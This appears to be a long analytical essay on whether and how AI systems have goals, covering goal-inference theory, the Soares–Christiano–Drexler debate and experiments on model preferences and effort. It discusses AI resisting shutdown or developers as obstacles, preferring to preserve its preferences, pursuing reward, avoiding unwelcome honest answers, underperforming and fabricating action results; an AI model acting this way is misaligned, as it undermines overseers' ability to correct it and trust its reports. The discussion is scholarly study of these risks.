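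If a system's behaviour only has to be among the best possible in some imagined world, every system passes the test, because an observer can imagine a world in which nothing the system does affects its chances of success. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter test, in which the system's behaviour has to be the *only* best behaviour in the imagined world. They show that all deterministic systems pass this test and no others do.

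A system that sometimes chooses at random is mixing several fixed policies. If the mixture does as well as possible, each of those policies would do equally well on its own, so the system's behaviour is not the only best one. For a deterministic system, the observer can imagine a world in which any departure from what it actually does makes success impossible, so no other behaviour does as well. She could say, for example, that a brick believes it would fail if it moved. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the full proofs.

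McGregor and colleagues regard this as a challenge to Orseau's approach, since agents' behaviour has no special feature that the behaviour of other deterministic systems lacks. But Orseau and colleagues can accept that every system has some description as an agent, because their method depends on how well each description predicts and how much weight it gets beforehand. The description that gives the brick its strange belief would get very little weight. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't yet be used to tell which attributions are better, and doubt that explaining behaviour by such a belief will often be useful.

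McGregor and colleagues also show how a goal can distort the beliefs that an observer infers. Suppose a woman wants at least one message to reach a friend. She sends a text, which has a 90 percent chance of arriving, but she will never find out whether it did. If it arrived, the friend's mobile is on and a second text would arrive too. If it didn't, the mobile is off and only a call to his landline will reach him. She should ring the landline, because her next action matters only if the text failed. Someone who saw only the call might conclude that she believes the mobile is off, though she thinks it is probably on. The researchers prove that in their framework an observer can always attribute beliefs that change in this way, as if the system kept learning that it had not yet succeeded.

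### One record, three explanations

Suppose that a man takes the stairs to his office every morning, although there is a lift. At least three explanations fit:

| What he values | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs 1, lift 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Takes the stairs |
| Stairs −1, lift 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Takes the stairs |
| Neither | Follows a fixed habit | Takes the stairs |

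Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is then

π = p(R).

An observer who knows a system's policy π, which describes how it behaves, has one equation, p(R) = π, with two unknowns: the reward R and the planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner. For example, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p applied to −R produces exactly the same policy as p applied to R.

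More data does not solve this problem. Langosco and colleagues learned more about the CoinRun agent by moving the coin, because they didn't know what it would do. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation would add nothing. The dieter's behaviour could still fit either a woman who wants the cake or one who wants to skip it but plans badly.

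Choosing the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. A helper who accepted the second explanation of the man on the stairs would try to get him into the lift. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever a helper does, the observed behaviour is consistent with some reward under which the helper's result falls short of the best possible one by at least half as much as the worst possible result would.

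The same ambiguity arises when someone may have changed a person's wants. An advertising system that gets people to buy a product may infer from their purchases that they like it. But the same purchases could result whether the advertisements gave people a new desire, which they now satisfy sensibly, or left their desires unchanged and made them choose badly.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

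Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. They show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help to identify a system's goal from its behaviour.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a woman's behaviour is a million bits long. An observer can turn it into an explanation by adding either "she wants nothing, and this program is her habit" or "she values doing whatever this program does, and always does what she values most". Either addition might take a hundred bits. An explanation based on her real goals and weaknesses also has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. The two empty explanations are therefore always close to the simplest.

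The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe exactly how she falls short of what she wants. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate explanation has to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so her behaviour alone doesn't settle which of her choices reflect her goals and which are mistakes. If all this takes an extra thousand bits, an observer who halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit will practically rule out the realistic one.

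Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but call it a conjecture. Their result about the opposite reward doesn't depend on it. Adding two minus signs to an explanation makes it only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a woman wants from what she wants to avoid. These results hold for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable programming languages. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single symbol, but they would have to know the correct explanation first.

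One possible objection is that the habit explanation conflicts less with the goal explanation than it seems to. If the shortest program for the woman's behaviour works by scoring her options and choosing the best, then calling it a habit only renames her goal. On the internal view, she has the goal whatever an observer calls it. The proof can't cover how the program works, because it treats a policy only as a list of what she would do.

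Some theories of desire also rule out a man who always does what he least wants to do. On Smith's theory, a man who reliably avoids the lift can't mainly want to take it. Under Dennett's rule, an observer should begin by assuming that the man is rational, which also rules him out. But if desire requires attraction, such a man is possible. He could hate every step of the stairs and still climb them each morning, and his climbing would not show whether he hated them.

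### Assumptions that narrow the choice

To choose among the explanations, an observer has to assume something about what the system is likely to want or how well it pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and say that observation alone can't supply them. The most common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the man who always does his worst, but it also leads the observer to read a systematic mistake as a preference if the person makes it often enough. Evans and colleagues avoided some of these misreadings by assuming that people may discount future rewards hyperbolically. Dennett's list of basic desires, such as food and comfort, is an assumption about what people want rather than how they plan.

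Much stronger assumptions give a much more definite answer. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and keeps exactly the same goal in new environments, and if the observer can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

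People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Someone observing people can use these assumptions because she is a person herself, but a developer studying a language model can't rely on them.

She may, however, be able to look inside the model. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show why this helps. Alice has a full house that would lose to Bob only if he held the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding, so they will compare hands. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals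 are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called if it was above one half, or estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called if it was below one half. This would settle the question only if the variables meant what their names suggested. Brains and trained networks have no named variables to read, so an observer would still have to work out what their inner states represent. If Alice were human, most people would watch her play another hand in which she knew Bob's cards. That would usually be enough, because they already assume a great deal about people.

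### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They argue against both measures of behaviour, especially MEG, and attempts to find goals inside a system.

They first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. No path is now better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They object that a definition like MEG's then makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But they acknowledge that MEG gives every mouse in this grid a score of 0, which they take to mean that all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. It is more natural to say that this grid provides no evidence either way, and that the observer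 should test the mouse in a grid that contains cheese. A similar reply applies to their example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Whatever goal an observer names, someone can ask whether the mouse's goal includes a further condition. Similarly, a tennis player who wants to win may or may not want to win in under an hour.

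Experiments can settle many of these questions. A researcher can swap one piece of cheese for another, or offer the mouse some other food. But experiments can't settle all of them, because the list of possible conditions is endless. There can still be a fact about whether the mouse wants cheese. People's desires are often vague in the same way. Someone who orders soup may have no view about whether she wants it at 70 degrees or 72, but it is still true that she wants soup.

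Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice looking for the same cheese. If the mice are competing, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. When one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG's models assume a single agent, and the known methods for several agents quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't make goals less objective, just as a chess position can have a best move that no computer has time to find.

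Xu and Rivera (2024) take an internal approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They train a classifier to distinguish policies produced by optimising a reward from random policies and from policies optimised for a different kind of reward. In their experiments on language models, they trained some copies of a model on the error at a single word-piece in each text and others on the error at every word-piece. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when the models had learned from a different set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera regard training on fewer word-pieces as analogous to rewarding only a few outcomes, which they associate with goal-directedness. The classifier clearly detects something about how the models were trained, but showing that this is a goal takes a further argument.

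Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more general problem that different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

The classifiers' failure is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside systems. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the kind of classifier they used may explain it, though they tried both linear and non-linear ones. The networks were also only sorting points into groups, which few people would call pursuing a goal. And because the researchers had chosen each network's task, there was a fact about which task it had learned. The failure shows that this fact was hard to read from the weights by that method.

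They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might learn to look for something yellow and so find cheese without any concept of cheese. Someone who looked inside the mouse would find "yellow" but not "cheese". This is a good objection to the view that a system's internal states alone settle what it wants. But a fact about a thing can depend on something outside it and still be objective. A man's weight depends on which planet he is standing on, and whether he is an uncle depends on his siblings.

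The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that measures of goal-directedness are relative in roughly the way that speed is. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, but we can't say how fast he is going without saying relative to what. Similarly, once an observer has specified the goal, the choices, the conditions and the alternative explanation, the mouse's behaviour determines its score. If it goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.28 bits, whatever she hoped to find. Dennett takes the same view of how well the intentional stance works.

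The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting a mouse's score for cheese into its score for yellow things. Saying that one AI model is more goal-directed than another is therefore nearly meaningless unless both have faced the same choices. Rajcic and Søgaard are right to insist on this. They also accept the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings, so their position is closer to that of MacDermott and colleagues than their paper's title suggests.

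One proposed alternative is to watch many agents interact in realistic simulations, without first trying to define or detect their goals. This could well reveal dangerous behaviour that a test with one agent would miss. But a simulation only produces more behaviour, so anyone trying to infer a goal from it would still face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural and internal evidence. They had a language model move through a grid towards a goal square. When the model takes a wrong turn, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is pursuing the goal weakly or has misread the grid. So they trained classifiers to recover from its internal activity roughly where it took itself and the goal to be, and found that its moves broadly made sense given this rough map. Recovering a map from the activity doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose its moves.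 But if it does, a wrong turn may be a mistake about the grid, in which case it isn't evidence that the model lacks the goal.

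## Whether success at long tasks brings wanting with it

A system that runs an engineering project for months has thousands of chances to go wrong, while a language model crossing a small grid has only a few. In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a system is unlikely to finish such a project unless it steers back towards the result whenever something knocks it off course. He counts this as wanting "in the behaviorist sense". The AI systems of the time did badly at long projects and seemed to want very little, which Soares considered more or less the same fact.

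### Why a long task needs steering

Soares starts from the point that nobody can plan a long project completely in advance. Suppose a drug project takes 20 experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would have to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. A system that waits for each result before deciding what to do next makes only 20 decisions, but it has to keep aiming at the same drug. If it took up a new project whenever an experiment failed, it would hardly ever finish one.

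Longer tasks also require more reliability. If a task contains n obstacles, and a system overcomes each independently with probability r, it finishes with probability rⁿ. To finish half the time, it needs an 87 percent chance of overcoming each obstacle if there are five, and a 99.3 percent chance if there are a hundred. Its designers can't foresee each of a hundred obstacles, so it needs a general skill at noticing obstacles and getting past them.

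Soares expects the system to pursue a mixture of things that went along with success in training, not necessarily what its trainers intended. In much the same way, people want good meals and admiring friends rather than as many descendants as possible. If the system has picked up the wrong target, a developer who tries to switch it off is one more obstacle to reaching it.

One reader accepted that the argument applies to plans that run into surprises as they are carried out, but was less sure that it applies to design work, where fewer unexpected events can disrupt the work.

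### The blender that fetches its own apples

Soares illustrates his definition with an example from a conversation between Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander had suggested that GPT-2, an early language model, had the goal of imitating text, since it did so very consistently. Yudkowsky replied that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He then imagined a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the kitchen counter, used wires from an electrical socket to burn its way into the fruit store, and blended the apples it found there. If it did this in several houses, he would say it probably had some sort of goal. It would keep reaching the same result from different starting points, which would be very unlikely if nothing were steering it there.

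On Dennett's view, the blender would want apples even if it didn't long for them and didn't work like a human brain. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares claims that it does either of these things. Someone who holds the internal view would first ask whether the blender was itself optimising for blended apples or had only been optimised to blend them.

Soares also treats wanting as a matter of degree. He counts a chess program's ability to win however its opponent moves as a little wanting. The program can plan many moves ahead, but, as a critic pointed out, it does nothing to stop someone from turning the board over or refusing to move its pieces. Yudkowsky similarly describes AlphaGo as a planner with a very narrow subject. So the length of a plan is a poor guide to how much a system wants, unless the plan also has to survive many kinds of interference.

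### Christiano's question about X and Y

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that Soares had overstated the connection. A system that is very good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" may not want X, because it might answer just as well if someone asked about Y. If a dispatcher asked a model how to complete the most deliveries by Friday, it would find a way round a closed bridge. If she asked how to delay the most deliveries, it would find a way to do that too.

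A defender of Soares objected that this shows only that a system can plan for X without wanting X, not that it can plan for X without wanting anything. A person who explains how someone might destroy the world doesn't want to destroy it, but he does want to answer the question, probably to serve some further goal.

But wanting to give a good answer is very different from wanting the result the answer describes. Another participant noted that a system can explain how to solve a problem without solving whatever gets in the way of the explanation. For example, a model that is rerouting lorries doesn't look for a generator if a power cut interrupts it.

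Soares had earlier replied to people who hoped a system that only answers questions would be enough. He argued that even in chess, no system can list all its moves in advance, because there are too many possible games. It has to see each position as it arises, and by then it is effectively playing. But Christiano's supporters saw no reason why asking a model for the next step 500 times should give it a want that it lacked when asked once.

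### The model and the loop around it

An ordinary AI agent gets each next step this way. A program gives the model a goal and the latest results, carries out the action it proposes, and repeats the process until the job is done. The model on its own may want nothing, but the model and the loop together return to the goal after every setback, so on Soares's definition the larger system wants it. A company can work similarly, pursuing a ten-year plan with employees who mostly want to satisfy their bosses. One participant objected that a company succeeds only because its members want things, which is true, but few of them need to want anything ten years away.

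Soares's definition applies equally whether engineers built the loop or training produced something like it inside the model, but which of these happened greatly affects what people can do about the want. If engineers wrote the goal into the loop, they know what it is and can replace it by editing a line. They can also follow what the model is doing by reading the plans it writes along the way, as long as those plans are accurate.

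Christiano thinks the argument is persuasive because it switches between two meanings of "want". In the first, a system wants whatever it is instructed to achieve, and finds ways around obstacles. Language-model agents already did this in 2023. In the second, a system has wants that its developers can't control and may not discover by testing. Only this second kind of wanting supports the conclusion that the system will resist its developers. Success at long tasks is good evidence of the first kind, but the second needs other evidence.

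Soares's defender agreed that a want people could see and change would be much safer, but said it would still be a want. How far people can control it is a separate question. Both sides also agreed that the reassurance depends on where the agent gets its ability. If most of it comes from training with rewards rather than a loop that engineers wrote, editing a line may no longer change what the agent pursues. This matters more than it did in 2023, because developers now train agents on whole tasks.

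The type of training would matter too. Suppose a company wants an agent to complete a six-month project. It could reward the agent only for the final result, which would be slow and expensive. Or it could have a person review each hour of work and rate how useful the actions look. An agent trained on these ratings might contribute to the project while aiming only for the reviewer's next rating. It might also perform worse than an agent trained on final results, though nobody in the exchange knew by how much.

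### Why a trained system might want reward

Christiano does expect more powerful systems to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that gets high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes along with it. Or it might want something else that it could get during training only by earning reward, as a student who cares only about getting into medical school works for good marks in every subject.

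The CoinRun agent shows why variety in training matters. Going right earned it the reward only because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. An agent that learns to write programs, answer customers and check accounts will find few shortcuts that work on all its tasks. But the tasks are still alike in that something scores the result.

The agent could have learned to pursue something other than reward, such as a separate aim for each kind of task or an aim close to what its developers intended. To pursue reward, it would also need some idea of what reward is, though a model trained on text about machine learning could well have one.

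Christiano ties wanting to general competence and success under reward, not to the length of the tasks. On his view, a model that did thousands of varied ten-minute jobs could come to want reward without ever attempting a long project. One of Soares's defenders thought this claim was a stronger version of Soares's own, but the two claims tie wanting to different things.

### Drexler's case against expecting drives

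Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that people expect a capable AI to want things because every intelligence they have known evolved biologically. Evolution selects among whole organisms, favoring those that survive and reproduce, so animals' abilities developed to serve those ends. Training adjusts a network's settings to improve its scores on tasks, and those scores do not normally depend on whether the system continues to exist.

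Drexler finds a closer parallel in the breeding of domestic animals. Farmers have bred dairy cattle to give far more milk than their wild ancestors, and the cattle now depend on human care. He expects AI systems to show *responsive agency* by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role. Training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds to Drexler's point that a language model will stay idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

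That shows that the model doesn't start its own projects, but Soares's argument is about what a system does once it has a project. Someone may have to start an agent, but it can then take hundreds of steps without further human input.

Drexler's title is also much stronger than his argument. He accepts that AI systems can learn goal-directed behaviour from training with rewards or from training on human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and get their way. He calls this *contingent agency*, because it depends on how people build and train a system. In his January 2026 revision of the essay, *The Resource Frame*, he added that he does not deny that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways.

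Drexler's argument counts against an inborn drive to survive, but Soares's argument doesn't depend on one. If an agent halfway through a two-day job acts on the goal of finishing, it has a reason to stay switched on until the job is done. Drexler grants that this reasoning holds for systems that really act on final goals, but he thinks designers can avoid building such systems. Instead, some systems would propose plans, people would choose among the plans, and other systems would carry out limited parts and check the results.

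He also argues that the burden of proof is unequal, since his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI would become dangerous, while he needs only one design that would not. This is a good answer to a universal claim, but a warning about what developers will probably build doesn't have to cover every design. One participant in the exchange with Soares expected people to turn any good question-answering system into an agent very quickly, because a system that does things is more useful than one that only explains them.

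An agent could also steer stubbornly toward a goal during a long task and then let the goal go when the task ends. Another participant compared many human wants to a business that makes apple pies. While pies are profitable, the business finds new suppliers and replaces broken ovens. When pies stop being profitable, it closes, and nobody fights to keep it open.

### From minutes to hours

When Soares wrote, AI systems failed at most long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how well models do at long tasks by their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

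In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is over 270 times GPT-4's figure, or about eight doublings in three years. The exact numbers are uncertain, though no plausible correction would bring the horizon back to minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

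Both sides can accept these figures. On Soares's definition, systems that get past more obstacles want more than GPT-4 did. Christiano had already granted that language-model agents steer around obstacles, so he wouldn't be surprised that they got better at it. In 2023 he asked for an example of a task that AI systems wouldn't manage until they wanted things. He worried that people would still be making Soares's argument after AI had sped up research tenfold. One participant replied that systems that sped up research that much on their own would count as wanting things at least as strongly as a person does. But without an agreed threshold, someone can always explain a system's lack of wants by saying that its tasks are still too short.

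A critic of Soares gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI systems could write novels that judges would prefer to a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. He was 85 percent confident that, if this happened, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others answered that nobody knew how to measure how tool-like a system is, and that most of the disagreement was about this.

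The positions still suggest different expectations about today's agents. Soares should expect agents with longer horizons to hold on to their targets more firmly, including targets nobody gave them, and to treat restrictions as obstacles more often. Christiano should expect an agent's target to change with its instructions, except where training has taught it to pursue reward or something close to it. Drexler should expect equally capable agents to differ greatly, depending on how people trained and organised them.

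METR's horizons record only whether a model completed its tasks, so we can't use them to decide between these expectations. An agent that cares about writing a working program could have the same horizon as one that cares only about passing the final check. Models with longer horizons also tend to be more competent in general, so we can't use the figures to tell Soares's explanation from Christiano's. A better test would compare how two equally competent models respond to being interrupted, one trained on a few long projects and the other on many short jobs.

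The developer could try something similar with her agent. Halfway through a long job, she could tell it to leave the tests alone and write the manual instead. If it switches to the manual and works around the next five obstacles to finishing it, it was persisting at whatever she told it to do. If it keeps going back to the tests, she has found a target that she can't change just by asking.

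## What experiments on AI models show about their goals

Researchers have run larger versions of the tests the developer could run on her agent. They have given models thousands of choices, measured how hard the models work, compared what they say with what they choose, and looked inside them for plans.

### Consistent choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. The models could answer only "A" or "B" to show which state of the world they would prefer. The researchers usually repeated each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes so that a habit of answering A would cancel out.

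Choices are inconsistent if they form a cycle, as when a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

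P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, the horse has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84 percent of the time.

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and this formula summarises a model's choices among them with 1,000 numbers. It also predicted choices the researchers had not used to fit it, more accurately for larger models. By Dennett's compression test, these models' answers contain a real pattern, so the experiment supports the intentional stance.

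The pattern extends a little beyond choosing A or B. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 percent of the time. Larger models also rated an outcome lower if it involved reversing one of their own strong preferences. This looks like a preference about their own preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

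The models chose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. The larger models' answers came closer to hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that leads the dieter to break her plan. But the models received no money, so nothing tempted them the way a slice of cake tempts her. They may just have learned how people answer such questions.

Someone who holds the internal view can accept all these figures and still ask where the answers come from. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In the largest models, the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities. This doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose, and the same limitation applies to the rough map that Arghal and colleagues recovered from their agent.

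The researchers also retrained a small model on about 10,000 comparisons to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The training therefore changed something that many of its answers share, and this is at least a step towards finding a common source for them.

### When the wording changes the answer

Critics doubt that such answers reflect anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys that measure how closely a model's values match those of a particular culture. They tested whether the results describe the model or depend on the survey's design, and found significant limitations in the method. *Framing Matters* (2026) cites many studies in which models gave different answers to questions that meant the same thing.

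Some rewordings give a reasonable person grounds to answer differently, so *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses pairs of proposals that differ only in a negation. For example, a model that agrees that a doctor should tell her patient the truth ought to disagree that she should not. If it agrees with both, a subtle difference in meaning cannot justify its answers.

Mazeika and colleagues had themselves checked whether wording affected their results. They put the questions to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and within long software logs. The utilities were highly correlated across these variations.

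Both findings could be right. A model might always prefer the kayak to the asteroid but switch between the kayak and the horse whenever someone rephrases the question. The switches would barely affect a correlation across 500 outcomes. In Steiner's terms, only the first preference is competent, so a Goodhart-style account explains the combined evidence well. Dennett could accept it too, since a real pattern can contain errors.

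When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, because treating these answers as ties makes the utilities fit the model's other choices better. A habit of answering A when nothing else favours either option would have the same effect, so the better fit doesn't show that the model represents itself as indifferent.

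### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *Utility Engineering*, models chose between hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore required 20 models to start work on the tasks they chose. Simon Goldstein, who argued in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have desires, helped supervise the project.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 10 temperatures or 20, or writing two metaphors or four. When tedious and creative jobs required the same length of output, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

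In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues put this preference at 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. This means that if two questions differed only in this respect, a model would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86 percent of the time.

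Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then wrote questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every kind of question that people had asked. The researchers think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since training often rewards models for doing tedious work.

A less interesting explanation of the leisure result is that a model may choose a question because it is already likely to produce the kind of text that answers it. Similarly, it may choose the shorter list of temperatures because the people whose writing it learned from would do so. Several models also strongly favored the option in a particular position, which the researchers had to correct for statistically.

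Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so these explanations don't count against their result. The result supports the dispositional theory of desire, at least if the models have something like beliefs about what each choice involves, but it gives little support to theories that require attraction. Heathwood could accept all the figures and still deny that a model finds sorting 160 words unpleasant. The experiment didn't test whether the models had any reaction comparable to the boredom that might lead a clerk to choose the shorter list.

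### Effort towards a given goal

A system may choose a goal consistently and still do little to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal stated in the prompt. MEG gives a low score to a system that fails through lack of skill. Everitt and colleagues' measure allows for skill:

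goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, even if it did the task badly. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, so averaging several measurements gave a better estimate.

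In an invented example, randomly chosen pairs of blocks make towers 15 centimetres high on average. A model would average 17 if it measured as carefully as it can, but it averages 16.4. Its score is (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.7.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers gave it each part of the task separately. For example, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the whole task by a model that made errors of this size but always chose the blocks it estimated were tallest.

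Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. The towers it built were not the best possible.

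Longer prompts did not explain the loss of accuracy. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait. Telling models to "really go for it" improved their results somewhat, and telling them that their answers didn't matter made the results worse. Even when encouraged, the models performed well below their abilities.

The models sometimes used nearly all of their ability. In one task, they had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them, while random actions replaced a fifth of their own and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly for goal-directedness. Both built the towers about as well within the larger task as when building was all they had to do.

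The measure assumes that a model knows how to combine the parts of a task, since otherwise a low score might reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though on three tasks every model needed a hint that its first idea might not be the best. Like the scores Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, this one depends on which goal and which abilities the researchers chose to measure.

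More seriously, the researchers measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers or finish promptly, which would discourage them from measuring repeatedly. A model could therefore score poorly because the tower goal had little influence on it or because it also had a goal of finishing quickly. Similarly, knowing only how hard the dieter works at her diet doesn't tell us how much she wants cake.

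These results fit Goodhart-style accounts particularly well. "It wants an accurate height" describes a model quite well when measuring is its only job, and less well once it has to use the height for something else. A follower of Dennett can accept the same result by treating the model as less than fully rational, or by saying it has a second desire. On the internal view, researchers would have to find out whether the model represents a competing goal.

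Arghal and colleagues (2026) also wanted to avoid mistaking lack of skill for lack of effort, so they first tested their agent's basic abilities. Its behaviour stayed consistent when they changed its surroundings without making the task harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected what it did. An observer who saw the agent only in a grid without such cues could easily have overestimated how firmly it was pursuing its goal.

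Newer models have since overtaken all the models in the 2025 study, and the researchers could not test reasoning models reliably because those models often made up the results of their own actions. The low scores are therefore poor evidence about how much effort current agents make.

### Words against choices

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested whether 24 language models' choices matched the values they claimed to hold, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured each model's *stated* preferences by asking it which of two values it ranked higher, and its *revealed* preferences by giving it 3,000 moral dilemmas and recording which values its choices favoured.

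They compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −1. Suppose truthfulness comes first in what a model says but fifth in what it chooses, and the four values in between each move up one place. The sum of d² is 16 + 4, or 20, so ρ is about 0.97. A correlation has to be much lower than this before it shows a serious mismatch.

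The correlation depended on which answers the researchers allowed. When models had to choose a side every time, it varied widely between them and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 for that model when models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

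The higher figure makes sense if forced answers include many weak preferences that don't predict anything. Leaving out the neutral answers removes much of this noise. The third result is harder to interpret, because the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings and some models gave almost nothing but neutral answers. A correlation near zero may mean only that too few choices remained to rank the values properly, so it doesn't show that these models act against what they say.

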